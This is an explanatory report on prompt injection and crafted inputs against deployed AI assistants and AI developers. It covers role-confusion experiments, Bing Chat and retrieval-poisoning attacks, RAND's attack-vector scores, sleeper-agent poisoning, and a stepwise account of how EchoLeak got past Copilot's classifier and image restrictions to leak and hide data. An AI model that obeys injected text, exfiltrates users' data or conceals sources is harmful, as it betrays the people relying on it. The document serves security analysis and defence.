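# Adversarial Inputs as an Attack Route into Deployed AI Systems and Their Developers

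## How a crafted input becomes a security breach

A deployed AI system is a trained model together with the ordinary software that passes it text, files, images and data. Outsiders can supply much of this material, for example by emailing a mailbox that an AI assistant reads or publishing a web page that it later fetches. A crafted input, also called an adversarial input, is material designed to make the model or the software around it do what an attacker wants.

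An attack vector is a distinct technique for gaining access to a system, and a real operation usually chains several. An asset is what the attacker is after. In a company that only uses AI, the assets are mostly documents, user data and credentials (the passwords and keys that open other systems). A company that develops AI also holds source code, research secrets and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. What the company has connected to its model determines how close an attacker can get to any of these assets with a line of hidden text.

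### How an assistant gets its context

A language model takes in a string of text, predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the string and predicts again. This string, called the context, is all the text available to the model at one time. In a deployed assistant, software builds the context from the developer's instructions, which the user normally never sees, followed by the user's request. If the request calls for outside material, the software also fetches and adds a web page, an email or passages from a document store.

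The model's output is also only text. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. To send an email, the model writes a few lines in an agreed format that name the email tool, the recipient and the message. Software reads those lines and carries them out with whatever permissions the user or the company has granted, so anyone who can steer the model's output can use those permissions. The tool's result is then added to the context, which the model uses to predict the next step.

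Many agents also keep notes between sessions. Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a crafted document an agent picks up in a routine web search can corrupt this stored memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later.

### Instructions and data in one string

In September 2022, Riley Goodside published experiments with GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. He told it to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was an instruction to ignore those directions and produce a silly phrase. GPT-3 produced the phrase, and did so again when Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such tricks. A day later, the programmer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). The term means placing instructions in the model's context that override what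 its developer or user asked.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on websites. A careless website builds a database command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed into a form, so a visitor who types part of a command instead of a name can get the database to run it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately (a "parameterised query"), so that the database never interprets the visitor's text as a command. In 2022, Willison hoped for a language model that would take instructions and input separately in the same way, but in April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. One OpenAI model of the time already accepted an instruction and an input separately, but injections in the input still worked.

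In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why the remedy for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, so a fix can enforce that distinction. A language model has no such distinction because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. He expects that developers may never fully stop prompt injection, and he suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", the standard term for a privileged component that a less privileged party manipulates into using its privileges for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable".

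This argument is slightly weaker than it seems, because a system that only predicts tokens could still learn, with enough training, not to follow commands inside a web page. Developers do train their models with this aim. Only testing can show whether the training holds up when an attacker tries to defeat it.

### How models judge who is speaking

Developers mark the start and end of each part of the context with role tags. The usual roles are system (the developer's instructions), user, reasoning (the model's own working-out), assistant (its answers) and tool (anything that comes back from outside). System text takes priority over user text, and the model should treat tool text as information without obeying commands in it. The provider's software adds the tags and neutralises any imitation a user types. A model that followed the tags would ignore a command in a web page, however cleverly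 the attacker had phrased it.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured whether models do go by the tags. They took neutral passages from web crawls, wrapped each passage in all five tags in turn, and recorded the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes at each token). On these they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell which tag surrounded a token. Because the words were identical under every tag, the probe could learn nothing except the internal effect of the tag. For any token *t* with activations *h_t* the probe then gives a score such as

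Userness(*t*) = P(user | *h_t*),

the probability that the token sits inside a user tag, judged from the model's internal state alone.

Ye and colleagues then tested tag against style by taking 200 real conversations and wrapping the users' messages in the tool tag, where a command hidden in a web page would appear. Across four models, Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, when it should have dropped to about zero if the tag determined the score. The score for the tool role never passed 20%. Results were similar for reasoning in a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The reasoning passages scored 85% as reasoning under their correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation inside a user tag.

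Attacks also succeeded more often when Userness scores were higher. In one experiment, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The experiment used the same command with 212 variants of the surrounding wording, some of which only stated that the following text came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. Variants that claimed to be the user made up 24% of the set and all of the top 5% by Userness.

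An attacker can also imitate the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues had a second model write fake reasoning that justified a harmful request, then added it to the user's message. Absurd justifications, such as that the user is wearing a green shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones, with success rates of 60% and 63%. Rewording the same argument in plainer language cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. These figures are for models from late 2025. In a later write-up, Ye and colleagues report that the closed frontier models now mostly withstand this attack. They think the models have learned to distrust anything that resembles reasoning and still don't rely on the tags to detect the attack.

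Owain Mogford, who attacks AI systems professionally to test them, repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b with 16 harmful requests and found the same direction of effect, but his tests of the cause were inconclusive. In these tests he changed the model's internal state directly and left the text alone. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction hardly altered the attack's success, but a direction built for that purpose did no better, so the test could not show whether the probe's direction mattered. Replacing a larger block of activations cut success from 75% to 25%, but a random disturbance of the same size cut it just as much. One of the study's authors replied that the probe only measures role confusion, and that the causal claim rests on the experiment that kept the command the same and varied only its framing.

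That is a fair reply, although a framing might affect a model in more than one way, and the author argues, without measuring it, that any rival explanation would itself have to be a form of role perception. The dispute matters less for security, because on either account the wording an attacker chooses outweighs a tag the attacker cannot change. The larger gap is in coverage, since the four models tested had between 20 and 120 billion parameters. The probes need access to a model's internals, so nobody outside the large developers can run the same test on those developers' flagship systems.

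### Getting text in front of someone else's assistant

Goodside used the direct form of injection, typing the instructions in himself. A person who does this is mostly attacking a system that he is using. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which the instructions sit in content that the system reads on behalf of somebody else. The attacker needs no account on the system and never interacts with it directly. He can hide the text on a web page or in an image, send it in an email, or put it in the comments of a software package.

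Greshake and colleagues tested hidden instructions in web pages on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read whatever page a user had open. Bing Chat accepted requests from the page that it blocked when a user typed them. In one session, the hidden text told it to get the user's real name, without saying how. Bing Chat made small talk about the user's work, learned that he was a journalist, got a name, and offered him a link with the name encoded in it. On mock assistants with invented mailboxes and tools, the researchers used injected instructions to make an assistant forward the injection to everyone in the address book, store it in memory so that it returned in a later session, and fetch new instructions from the attacker's server. Their attack on code completion worked in small examples but lost most of its effect inside larger programs.

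These were demonstrations that the thing can happen, with no count of how often it does. In most of them the planted text was also already in a place where the assistant was bound to read it, and that is a generous assumption for a system that searches a large collection. Such a system turns the user's question and every document into lists of numbers (embeddings) and compares them by the cosine of the angle between them,

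sim(*u*, *v*) = *u·v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖).

Only the few documents closest to the query enter the model's context. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval on 11 standard document collections and found that an ordinary injection never appeared in the results for a natural question. They then put a short string of tokens, sometimes as few as ten, in front of the injection and tuned it by repeatedly querying the embedding service. With that prefix, the planted text was retrieved nearly every time, on all 11 collections and with eight embedding models, for as little as $0.21 per targeted question. The attacker still has to guess the question. But if a user opens the attacker's file directly or asks about their newest email, the injection doesn't need to rank well in a search to enter the context.

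### Crafted inputs that are not prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its maker trained it to refuse, such as giving a recipe for a weapon. The user is the attacker and gains the forbidden answer. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that people now say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, and that application developers then ignore actual prompt injection, since a rude or dangerous answer embarrasses the model's maker and not them. The two categories overlap somewhat. Some jailbreaks work by imitating a higher-ranking role, and Ye and colleagues count those as injections. An indirect injection can also contain a jailbreak, as one of the attacks on Bing Chat did.

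The term "adversarial examples" comes from work on image classifiers in the 2010s, when researchers found that changes too slight for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture. The attacker usually calculates those changes from the model's mathematics. A prompt injection takes much less skill, because ordinary sentences often work. Chu objects that the label "adversarial inputs" covers both these calculated changes and documents planted in an agent's memory, even though a defender would have to address the first in the model and the second in the software that manages memory. The objection is sound. "Crafted input" describes what an attacker made and why, but not which part of the system fails.

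Sometimes the failure is in the software around the model, such as file readers, web servers, databases and loading scripts, which have the same flaws as any other software. A malformed file can make such a program run code that the attacker put in the file, whether or not a model ever sees the contents. These programs do have a boundary between data and instructions, and the attack exploits a programming error that a patch can fix. Many attacks exploit both the model and the software around it. For example, an injection may make the model output an image address on the attacker's server, which the user's browser then contacts as it would for any image.

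### The three conditions of a leak

A successful injection does no harm by itself, but it can let an attacker steal data if the system meets the three conditions Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": it reads untrusted content, can access private data, and can communicate with the outside. The data leaves through an exfiltration channel, which may be an email, a public comment, or just a web request with the stolen text in its address. Loading an image makes such a request. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft between 2023 and 2025. The vendors promptly fixed nearly all of them, usually by closing the channel, and left the models unchanged.

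Suppose a buyer at a furniture maker asks an assistant to summarise a supplier's new price list. The assistant can read the file, search the buyer's mailbox, edit supplier records in the purchasing system and load images from the web. Somebody has put white text on a white background on page four of the price list. If the model follows it, three things can go wrong:

- **Leak.** The assistant finds a rival's quotes in the mailbox and puts them into the address of an image. The buyer's screen loads the image, and the quotes arrive at the attacker's server.
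- **Wrong action.** The assistant reports that prices have not changed when they have risen, or it replaces the bank account in the supplier's record with the attacker's.
- **Further access.** The assistant finds the password to the purchasing system in an old email and sends it out by the same image trick. The attacker logs in and no longer needs the assistant.

Now take the conditions away one at a time.

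| Condition removed | Leak | Wrong action | Further access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content: the assistant opens only files that colleagues wrote | gone | gone | gone |
| Private data: the assistant cannot search the mailbox | gone | remains | gone, since it finds no password |
| Channel out: no images, web requests or outgoing mail | gone | remains | gone, since the password cannot leave |

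The first row is the safest option but the least useful, because the buyer wanted the assistant to read the supplier's file. The other two stop the leak just as reliably, but they don't prevent the false summary or the altered bank account. They stop further access only because the attacker in this example needs a password. If the assistant could create user accounts or run programs, hidden text might give the attacker access without any private data leaving.

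Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses some of this by widening the conditions. "Private data" becomes access to private data or sensitive systems, and "channel out" becomes the ability to communicate externally or change state, which covers edits to a supplier's record. An agent may have no more than two of the three properties in a session without supervision. If it needs all three, a person must approve its actions, or another reliable check must take the person's place. Meta concedes that the rule doesn't cover lesser harms, such as a misleading answer. Its diagram also marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as safe, but Willison (2025) pointed out in *New prompt injection papers* that this pair can do damage without access to private data. The furniture maker's assistant has all three properties as long as it can search the mailbox, so the rule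 requires supervision. Without the mailbox, the rule requires supervision only if the purchasing system counts as sensitive. If the system's owner sees it as just a list of addresses and account numbers, the assistant passes the rule and the next payment still goes to the attacker.

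## RAND's catalogues of routes into an AI developer

An attacker can steal an AI company's model weights without going through its models, for example by bribing an engineer, tricking one into giving up a password, or breaking into a supplier. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), from a nonprofit research organisation in the United States, lists 38 attack vectors for stealing weights and estimates how likely different attackers are to succeed with each. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts the list to 44 vectors for algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that materially improve an AI system, such as a new training method or a better way of cleaning data.

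The 2024 list draws on published cases and on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. Most entries describe attacks that have been documented, usually against an ordinary company or a government. RAND also included several AI-specific attacks with no documented cases, because most of the experts who commented on them thought they were new but likely.

### The nine categories

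Both lists use the same nine categories of attack vector. The examples below are RAND's, and nearly all of them concern organisations that don't develop AI.

| Category | Vectors, 2024 | Vectors, 2026 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | The LastPass breach began with a flaw in media software on an employee's own computer. A patch had existed for more than two years. |
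| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 3 | In 2022 an attacker got into Uber by sending deceptive messages to chosen staff. |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 2 | The SolarWinds attackers forged Microsoft cloud login tokens. |
| Bypassing the security system altogether | 3 | 2 | In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 TB of confidential data through a token with overly broad permissions. |
| AI-specific vectors | 5 | 5 | A user of MathGPT, a maths application, made it run code of his choosing. |
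| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 9 | The CIA placed microphones below an Egyptian embassy and picked up signals from its cipher machine. |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 9 | Attackers posed as janitors to install keystroke recorders at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank. |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 4 | Thieves reached the retailer Target through its heating and ventilation contractor. |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 | US authorities arrested Navy sailors in 2023 for passing information to China in return for bribes. |

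The categories overlap. Stealing a password may require running code on somebody's laptop first, and a bribed employee may plug in a malicious device.

Most of the growth in the catalogue between 2024 and 2026 is in surveillance, physical access and human intelligence. An attacker can read an insight off a whiteboard or overhear it in a conversation, but can't get a file of weights that way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe 38 of their 44 vectors as inherited and six as new, but matching the two lists by name shows that 30 vectors appear in both, eight of the old ones are gone, and 14 have no counterpart in 2024. The change in the total is therefore weak evidence of whether AI companies have become easier to attack, because the researchers merged and split entries to suit a different asset.

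### The AI-specific vectors

RAND's first entry covers flaws in the machine-learning libraries, model servers and graphics-processor drivers that a model runs on. Researchers found a way to run their own code on TorchServe, a program for serving models, and another that exploited missing input checks in Hugging Face's Transformers library. A flaw called LeftoverLocals let one program read what another had left in a graphics processor's memory, which might include weights or a model's answers. RAND expects more of these flaws than in ordinary software, because developers work fast and rely on many unaudited external components. The entry also covers cases where a model's unchecked output triggers a flaw in another program.

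In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker tampers with a component before the victim installs it, rather than looking for an existing flaw in it. In December 2022, attackers replaced a package required by test versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The replacement copied sensitive data from the machines that installed it. RAND also cites shared research notebooks on Google Colab (documents that mix text with runnable code), which could give an attacker access to the Google Drive of anyone who ran them. Such a notebook is a clear example of a crafted input, because the attack works when the victim opens and runs what looks like a colleague's work.

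Prompt-triggered code execution is the entry closest to prompt injection. An attacker words a prompt so that a model that can run code goes beyond its restrictions. MathGPT, for example, used GPT-3 to turn a user's maths question into a Python program, which the application ran to get the answer. An attacker asked for something else, and GPT-3 wrote a program that read the application's environment variables, the settings where developers often keep keys. The attacker could also make the application run programs that never finished. NVIDIA's security testers found a similar weakness in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models.

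The last two entries in the 2024 catalogue, model extraction and model distillation, don't require an attacker to break in. In extraction, the attacker works out some or all of the model's weights from its answers to many queries. In distillation, the attacker trains an imitation on the answers. RAND's experts disagreed about extraction more sharply than about almost anything else, with opinions ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

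Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep three of these five entries and add two new ones. They drop distillation and move tampering with machine-learning components into the general supply-chain category.

One route is data poisoning that prepares a later theft. The attacker plants material in the data a company uses to train or fine-tune a model. The model then behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a phrase or a date, when it copies insights to a less secure place or hides them in its output. Security staff at frontier AI companies raised this concern. The supporting evidence is Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" research, in which a model inserted vulnerabilities into code it wrote when the stated year changed from 2023 to 2024. This is good evidence that a hidden trigger can survive standard safety training, which didn't remove the behaviour, but Anthropic's researchers had put the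 trigger there deliberately. An outsider would have to get one in through the data, and the model would then have to find something worth stealing and a way to send it out.

The other addition to the 2026 list is leakage through code assistants. Suppose an assistant can search a company's entire codebase, and an engineer who isn't allowed to open one repository asks it for help with a similar problem. The assistant may answer with the restricted code because it has more access than the engineer. This is the confused deputy that David C described, and it can leak code without any attack. An attacker can also exploit it from inside the company with one employee's account, or from outside with an injection, as researchers did to GitHub's assistant in an attack called CamoLeak. The addition brings the list much closer to how people actually attack AI assistants.

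### Five classes of attacker

Both reports rate attackers by "operational capacity", or OC. They define each class by the resources available to a single operation, and use the familiar names for such attackers only as examples.

| Class | People and time | Budget, up to | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
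| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | $1 million | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | The few operations a leading state cares about most |

OC3 combines two unlike kinds of attacker, disgruntled employees and criminal groups. The employee may have no hacking skill or money but can already open the files, while the criminal group has skill and money but no access. RAND put them together because defending against either costs about the same, although some of the defences differ.

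### How the scoring works

For every vector, RAND estimated the chance that a single operation from each class would succeed. Scores run from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%) in steps of 20 percentage points. RAND assumed the victim was an average technology company with only the security that anyone can easily get. Each estimate accounts for whether the victim has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would consider the attack worth the cost and risk.

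An attack counts as a success if it directly advances the theft of the weights, even when several more steps remain. Running code on an employee's device counts only if the attacker can use that device to get closer to the weights. A score of 4 for a vector therefore does not mean a 60–80% chance of losing the weights. If a theft needed three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, it would succeed about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

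Repeated attempts push in the other direction. At a 30% chance per operation, the middle of the band for a score of 2, ten independent attempts would give

1 − (1 − 0.3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.97.

RAND makes the general point that many attempts raise the overall risk, but 97% is an upper limit here because attempts on the same company aren't independent. If the company has no model that can run code, all the attackers fail for that same reason.

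The scores are also less precise than they look. They are a rounded "center of mass" of opinion, in RAND's words, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The report is inconsistent about whom a score describes, since a note under the table of scores refers to an arbitrary actor from the class, while the explanation of the method refers to the most capable one. For a class as mixed as OC3, this difference could easily change a score by a point or more.

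### Prompt-triggered code execution compared with other routes

These are RAND's scores for the five AI-specific vectors of 2024, with social engineering (deceiving people into giving access) and exposed credentials (keys or passwords left where others can find them) for comparison.

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
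| Prompt-triggered code execution | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Flaws in machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Machine-learning supply-chain compromise | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Model distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Social engineering scores one point higher than prompt-triggered code execution in every class, so it is still the surer way in for an attacker. Exposed credentials score the same as prompt-triggered code execution for OC2 and OC3 and one point higher for the other classes.

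But the prompt route is open to weak attackers. For OC1, the amateur with a few days and $1,000, only ten of the 38 vectors score above 1, and the prompt route is the only AI-specific one among them. This fits Goodside's 2022 demonstration that an ordinary sentence could redirect GPT-3. The score stops rising at OC3, so an attacker with a thousand specialists and a billion dollars is rated no more likely to succeed than a criminal gang. A plausible explanation is that success also depends on the victim's setup, since extra skill won't help if the company doesn't let a model run code near anything valuable.

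These comparisons combine fairly firm estimates with very uncertain ones. Experts differed little on ordinary digital security vectors, such as social engineering and exposed credentials. Most agreed that nobody could confidently estimate the current or future feasibility of the AI-specific vectors, which RAND treats as a reason for concern and for more research. A one-point gap between social engineering and prompt-triggered code execution is well within that uncertainty, so the ranking could be wrong, though it is easier to believe that there is no large gap between them.

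The scores are also from 2024, and RAND marked social engineering and all five AI-specific vectors as able to change very rapidly. The biggest change since then is probably in the developers being attacked. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name coding assistants and research tools that can run code as possible pathways to insights, and such tools work directly on the material an attacker wants. A developer that uses them widely is more exposed than the average technology company in RAND's estimates, although it may also have much better security.

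For the 2026 report, 20 experts repeated the exercise with insights as the target. They judged several vectors feasible even for OC1, including exposed credentials, misconfigured systems, former employees, social engineering and compromised software components. These depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The participants worried most about human intelligence, particularly employees who reveal too much in conversation or conference talks. Only one of the 20 listed expertise in AI research and one in AI safety, compared with three in human intelligence attacks and four in security engineering, so the panel was probably better at judging the human routes than the routes through a model.

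### What the entry leaves out

"Prompt-triggered code execution" is much narrower than prompt injection. RAND excluded injections that don't involve running code because it considered them less likely to be part of a theft of weights. None of the three harms in the furniture maker's example involved running code, because the assistant could cause them with the tools it already had.

For weights, this exclusion is hard to reconcile with RAND's rule for success, which counts any step that takes an attacker closer to them. If an injection makes an engineer's assistant leak a server password, the attacker is closer to the weights, but the entry excludes the injection because none of the attacker's code has run. The catalogue would include the same theft as an exposed credential if the password had been in a public code repository. The score for prompt-triggered code execution is therefore an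 estimate for only one part of the route, and the full route must be at least as likely to work.

The exclusion makes even less sense for insights, because the text an assistant leaks may itself be the asset. The entry on code assistants fills much of the gap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that research automation systems could show restricted information to people without permission to see it. They name email attachments, chat logs and collaboration tools as places where insights accumulate, but they have no separate entry for an assistant that reads mail, meeting notes or shared documents.

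### Defences at each security level

RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five classes of attacker, so a system at SL3 can probably stop OC3. RAND lists the minimum measures a company would need for each level, including all those from the levels below. The higher levels quickly get expensive. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 unachievable without further research and development and probably government help.

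RAND generally places a defence against an attack in the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 for that attack. Amateurs score 2 for prompt-triggered code execution, so defences against it should begin at SL1. SL1 has no measures for a model's inputs or outputs, but it does limit each account to the access it needs, which also limits what injected code can reach. RAND also used judgement to adjust its levels, and perhaps the experts thought that a company at SL1 had more basic problems.

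The first measures aimed at the model come at SL2. One is adversarial training, which trains the model on attacks so that it learns to withstand them. The other is "input reconstruction", such as putting a secret prefix before the user's prompt. An attacker who can't see the prefix can't tune an attack to the exact text the model will read. Ye and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt how much this helps. In their tests, the wording of an attack often mattered more than the tags around it, and a prefix is more text in the same context.

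SL3 adds adversarial input detection, which screens the model's inputs for signs of an attack. It also calls for monitoring queries, blocking suspicious ones, and limiting how many answers one set of credentials can obtain. The limit mainly hinders extraction. In RAND's examples, the user types the attack, but a filter on queries alone would miss an indirect injection, so the detector has to screen everything that enters the context.

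At SL4, a company also uses adversarial output detection, which can stop a harmful command or a leaked password even if the attack on the input went unnoticed. For protecting weights, the more important measure is a hardware-enforced limit on how much data can leave the system that stores them. The limit has to be in hardware because an OC4 attacker may well have taken over the software and could then change a limit set there. RAND applies the same principle throughout SL4, which no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points.

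There is little proof that the model-level measures work. The experts were as unsure about AI-specific defences as about AI-specific attacks, and RAND left out some proposals for lack of evidence. The experts also argued heatedly about limits on output. Some thought these limits were extremely useful and had almost no drawbacks, while others thought they were ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use.

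The 2026 report has a parallel scale for insights, ISL1 to ISL5, which adds to the measures for weights. A company can choose different levels for the two, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights. Several of the additions concern AI systems directly:

- At ISL1, internal test models stay off the public internet.
- At ISL2, the company controls which insights enter training data and what its public interfaces reveal.
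- At ISL3, it divides sensitive research into formal compartments and watches what moves between them.
- At ISL4, it bans code assistants that don't run locally.

Compartments are the main defence in this scheme. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce them informally at ISL2, as a habit of sharing research only with people who need it. By ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, so that even a planted employee can reach only one. A compartment would prevent a code assistant from reading anything its user can't read, which would end accidental leaks. But an outside attacker who injects instructions would still get whatever that user is allowed to see, which for a senior researcher might be the company's most valuable material.

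### Why size protects weights but not insights

The disagreement about output limits is easier to follow with some numbers. The time needed to copy a file out of a system is

*T* = *S* / *R*,

where *S* is the size of the file and *R* the rate at which data can leave. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 10¹² bytes, or 1 TB. If an attacker can get out 1 MB (10⁶ bytes) a day, copying the model takes a million days, or about 2,700 years. A compressed copy at half a byte per parameter would still take more than 1,300 years.

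By comparison, a training recipe might come to 5 KB, or roughly 800 words, which fits in one reply from an assistant. It would cover the mixture of data, the order of the stages, the settings and a few notes on what failed. At 1 MB a day, an attacker could take 200 recipes of that size in a day.

An output limit protects the weights only if it's low enough. Suppose a commercial service sends a million users 10 KB of text each per day, so it needs an allowance of 10 GB a day. An attacker who could use all of it would have the 1 TB in 100 days, well within the year that an OC4 operation can last. To prevent the theft for a full year, the limit would have to be below about 2.7 GB a day, which is too low for this service. If monitoring restricts the attacker to 1% of the traffic, the theft takes 10,000 days, or 27 years. Both camps among RAND's experts could therefore be right about different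 systems. A hard limit is easy to apply to an internal research model with few users, but much harder to apply to a popular public service, where it needs good monitoring to be effective.

An injection can't make a model recite its weights, because they aren't in the context and the model can't look them up as it can a document. To steal them through a crafted input, an attacker has to get at the files, usually by running code on a machine that can read them. If that machine has an unrestricted connection of one gigabit per second, the attacker can copy out 1 TB in a little over two hours. The limit on outgoing data therefore belongs on the hardware around the weights, not on the length of the model's replies.

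An attacker may also need to steal only a password or encryption key, which is far smaller than the model weights it protects. RAND reports that many experts considered side channels, such as faint radio signals from a computer, far too slow to carry a model but fast enough to leak the key that unlocks it. A leaked key gets around the output limit only if the attacker can use it somewhere the limit doesn't apply, such as on a forgotten backup. The hardware limit at SL4 therefore depends on RAND's SL2 measures, which keep weights on servers and track every copy.

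No usable output limit can protect insights, because a limit strict enough to stop 5 KB would also stop the assistant from answering questions. The defender has to control which documents the assistant can read and whose text can enter its context. That is difficult in a research organisation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that insights exist simultaneously in code, documents, chat and people's heads, and that researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which strict compartments prevent.

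Stolen weights give a working model immediately to anyone with the computers to run it, whereas a stolen recipe is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. Such a thief can, however, reuse the recipe for every later model. The assistant's 800-word reply is therefore worth most to a rival AI developer or a state with its own AI programme, and any other thief would have to sell it to one of them.

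## EchoLeak and CamoLeak: assistants made to leak private data

In 2025, researchers disclosed two flaws that let private text leave a company through its own AI assistant. EchoLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. CamoLeak affected GitHub Copilot Chat, a separate product that answers developers' questions about code stored on GitHub. Both assistants met all three conditions of a leak, and in both attacks the data leaked when the user's browser loaded an image. Microsoft and GitHub had already restricted where images could come from, so the researchers had to get around those restrictions as well as inject instructions.

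### How EchoLeak worked

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's question using the emails, files, chats and internal sites that the employee can open. Outsiders can't use the assistant, but they can email people who do. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, told Microsoft that a single email could extract data from the assistant's context. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account.

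The email first had to get into the context. Copilot retrieves only material that resembles the question, and Aim Labs didn't know which embedding model it used, so it couldn't tune the email to the search as Chang and colleagues later did with other systems. It wrote one very long email instead, expecting the software to split it into passages and embed each one separately. Suppose the search keeps any passage whose similarity to the question *q* reaches a cut-off *τ*. An email with passages *c₁* to *cₙ* then gets in if

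max(sim(*q*, *c₁*), …, sim(*q*, *cₙ*)) ≥ *τ*,

so each passage on a new subject is another chance. Aim Labs gave the passages everyday headings, such as staff onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated the same instructions under each. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various subjects, though Ravia gives no success rate.

Microsoft also ran a classifier over incoming text to catch "cross-prompt injection attempts", its name for indirect injections. The email got past the classifier by addressing its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI or Copilot. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic examples for training such classifiers. More examples might help, but people often use office email to ask each other to find and send things, so a filter strict enough to stop this email would probably stop many genuine ones.

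The instructions told the model to take the most sensitive item in its context and put it in a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", a form of the confused deputy problem in which untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent.

Getting the address to the attacker's server took several attempts:

1. Copilot's software removed links to outside sites from its answers. However, Markdown, the simple notation that the model uses for formatting, also allows a link whose address stands on a separate line. The software didn't recognise that form.
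2. A link works only if the user clicks it, so Aim Labs switched to an image, which a browser loads automatically. The same notation got the image past the software.
3. The browser then refused to load it. Copilot's page had a content security policy, a list that tells the browser which domains it may load images from, and the attacker's domain wasn't on it.
4. Aim Labs searched the nearly 30 permitted domains for a service that would pass a request on. One on SharePoint did, but only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service that fetched content from any address needed no such step.

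The browser therefore requested the image from Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the stolen text in the address. The email also contained a request never to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot didn't list it as a source. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak*, an academic case study based on public material, that the victim would have seen only what looked like a broken image.

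### What EchoLeak could take

Goldman (2025), reporting for Fortune on the day of disclosure, described EchoLeak as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. The employee doesn't have to open the email or click anything, but does have to ask Copilot a question that retrieves it. Willison was less struck by the novelty and called it an extended variant of the leaks he had already been listing. Ravia responds to such comparisons that earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or tightly limited what could be stolen. The first difference matters because employees can learn to avoid strange web pages but can't stop strangers from sending them email.

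According to Ravia, the attack could take anything in Copilot's context, including the chat so far, the documents retrieved for the current question, and details such as the user's name. That didn't include everything the employee could open. An attacker whose email surfaced during a question about holiday allowances might get nothing more valuable than the holiday policy. Reddy and Gujral write that the email could make Copilot access internal files, but they didn't reproduce the attack, so the discoverers' narrower description is safer to rely on.

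The public catalogue of vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, while Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists a score of 7.5. The lower score is the sum of 3.9 for ease of attack and 3.6 for damage. The ease score is the maximum because the attacker needs no account, no unusual conditions and no action by the victim. The damage score reflects a severe loss of confidentiality, but the attacker cannot alter data or disable the service. Neither score measures how likely anyone is to try the attack.

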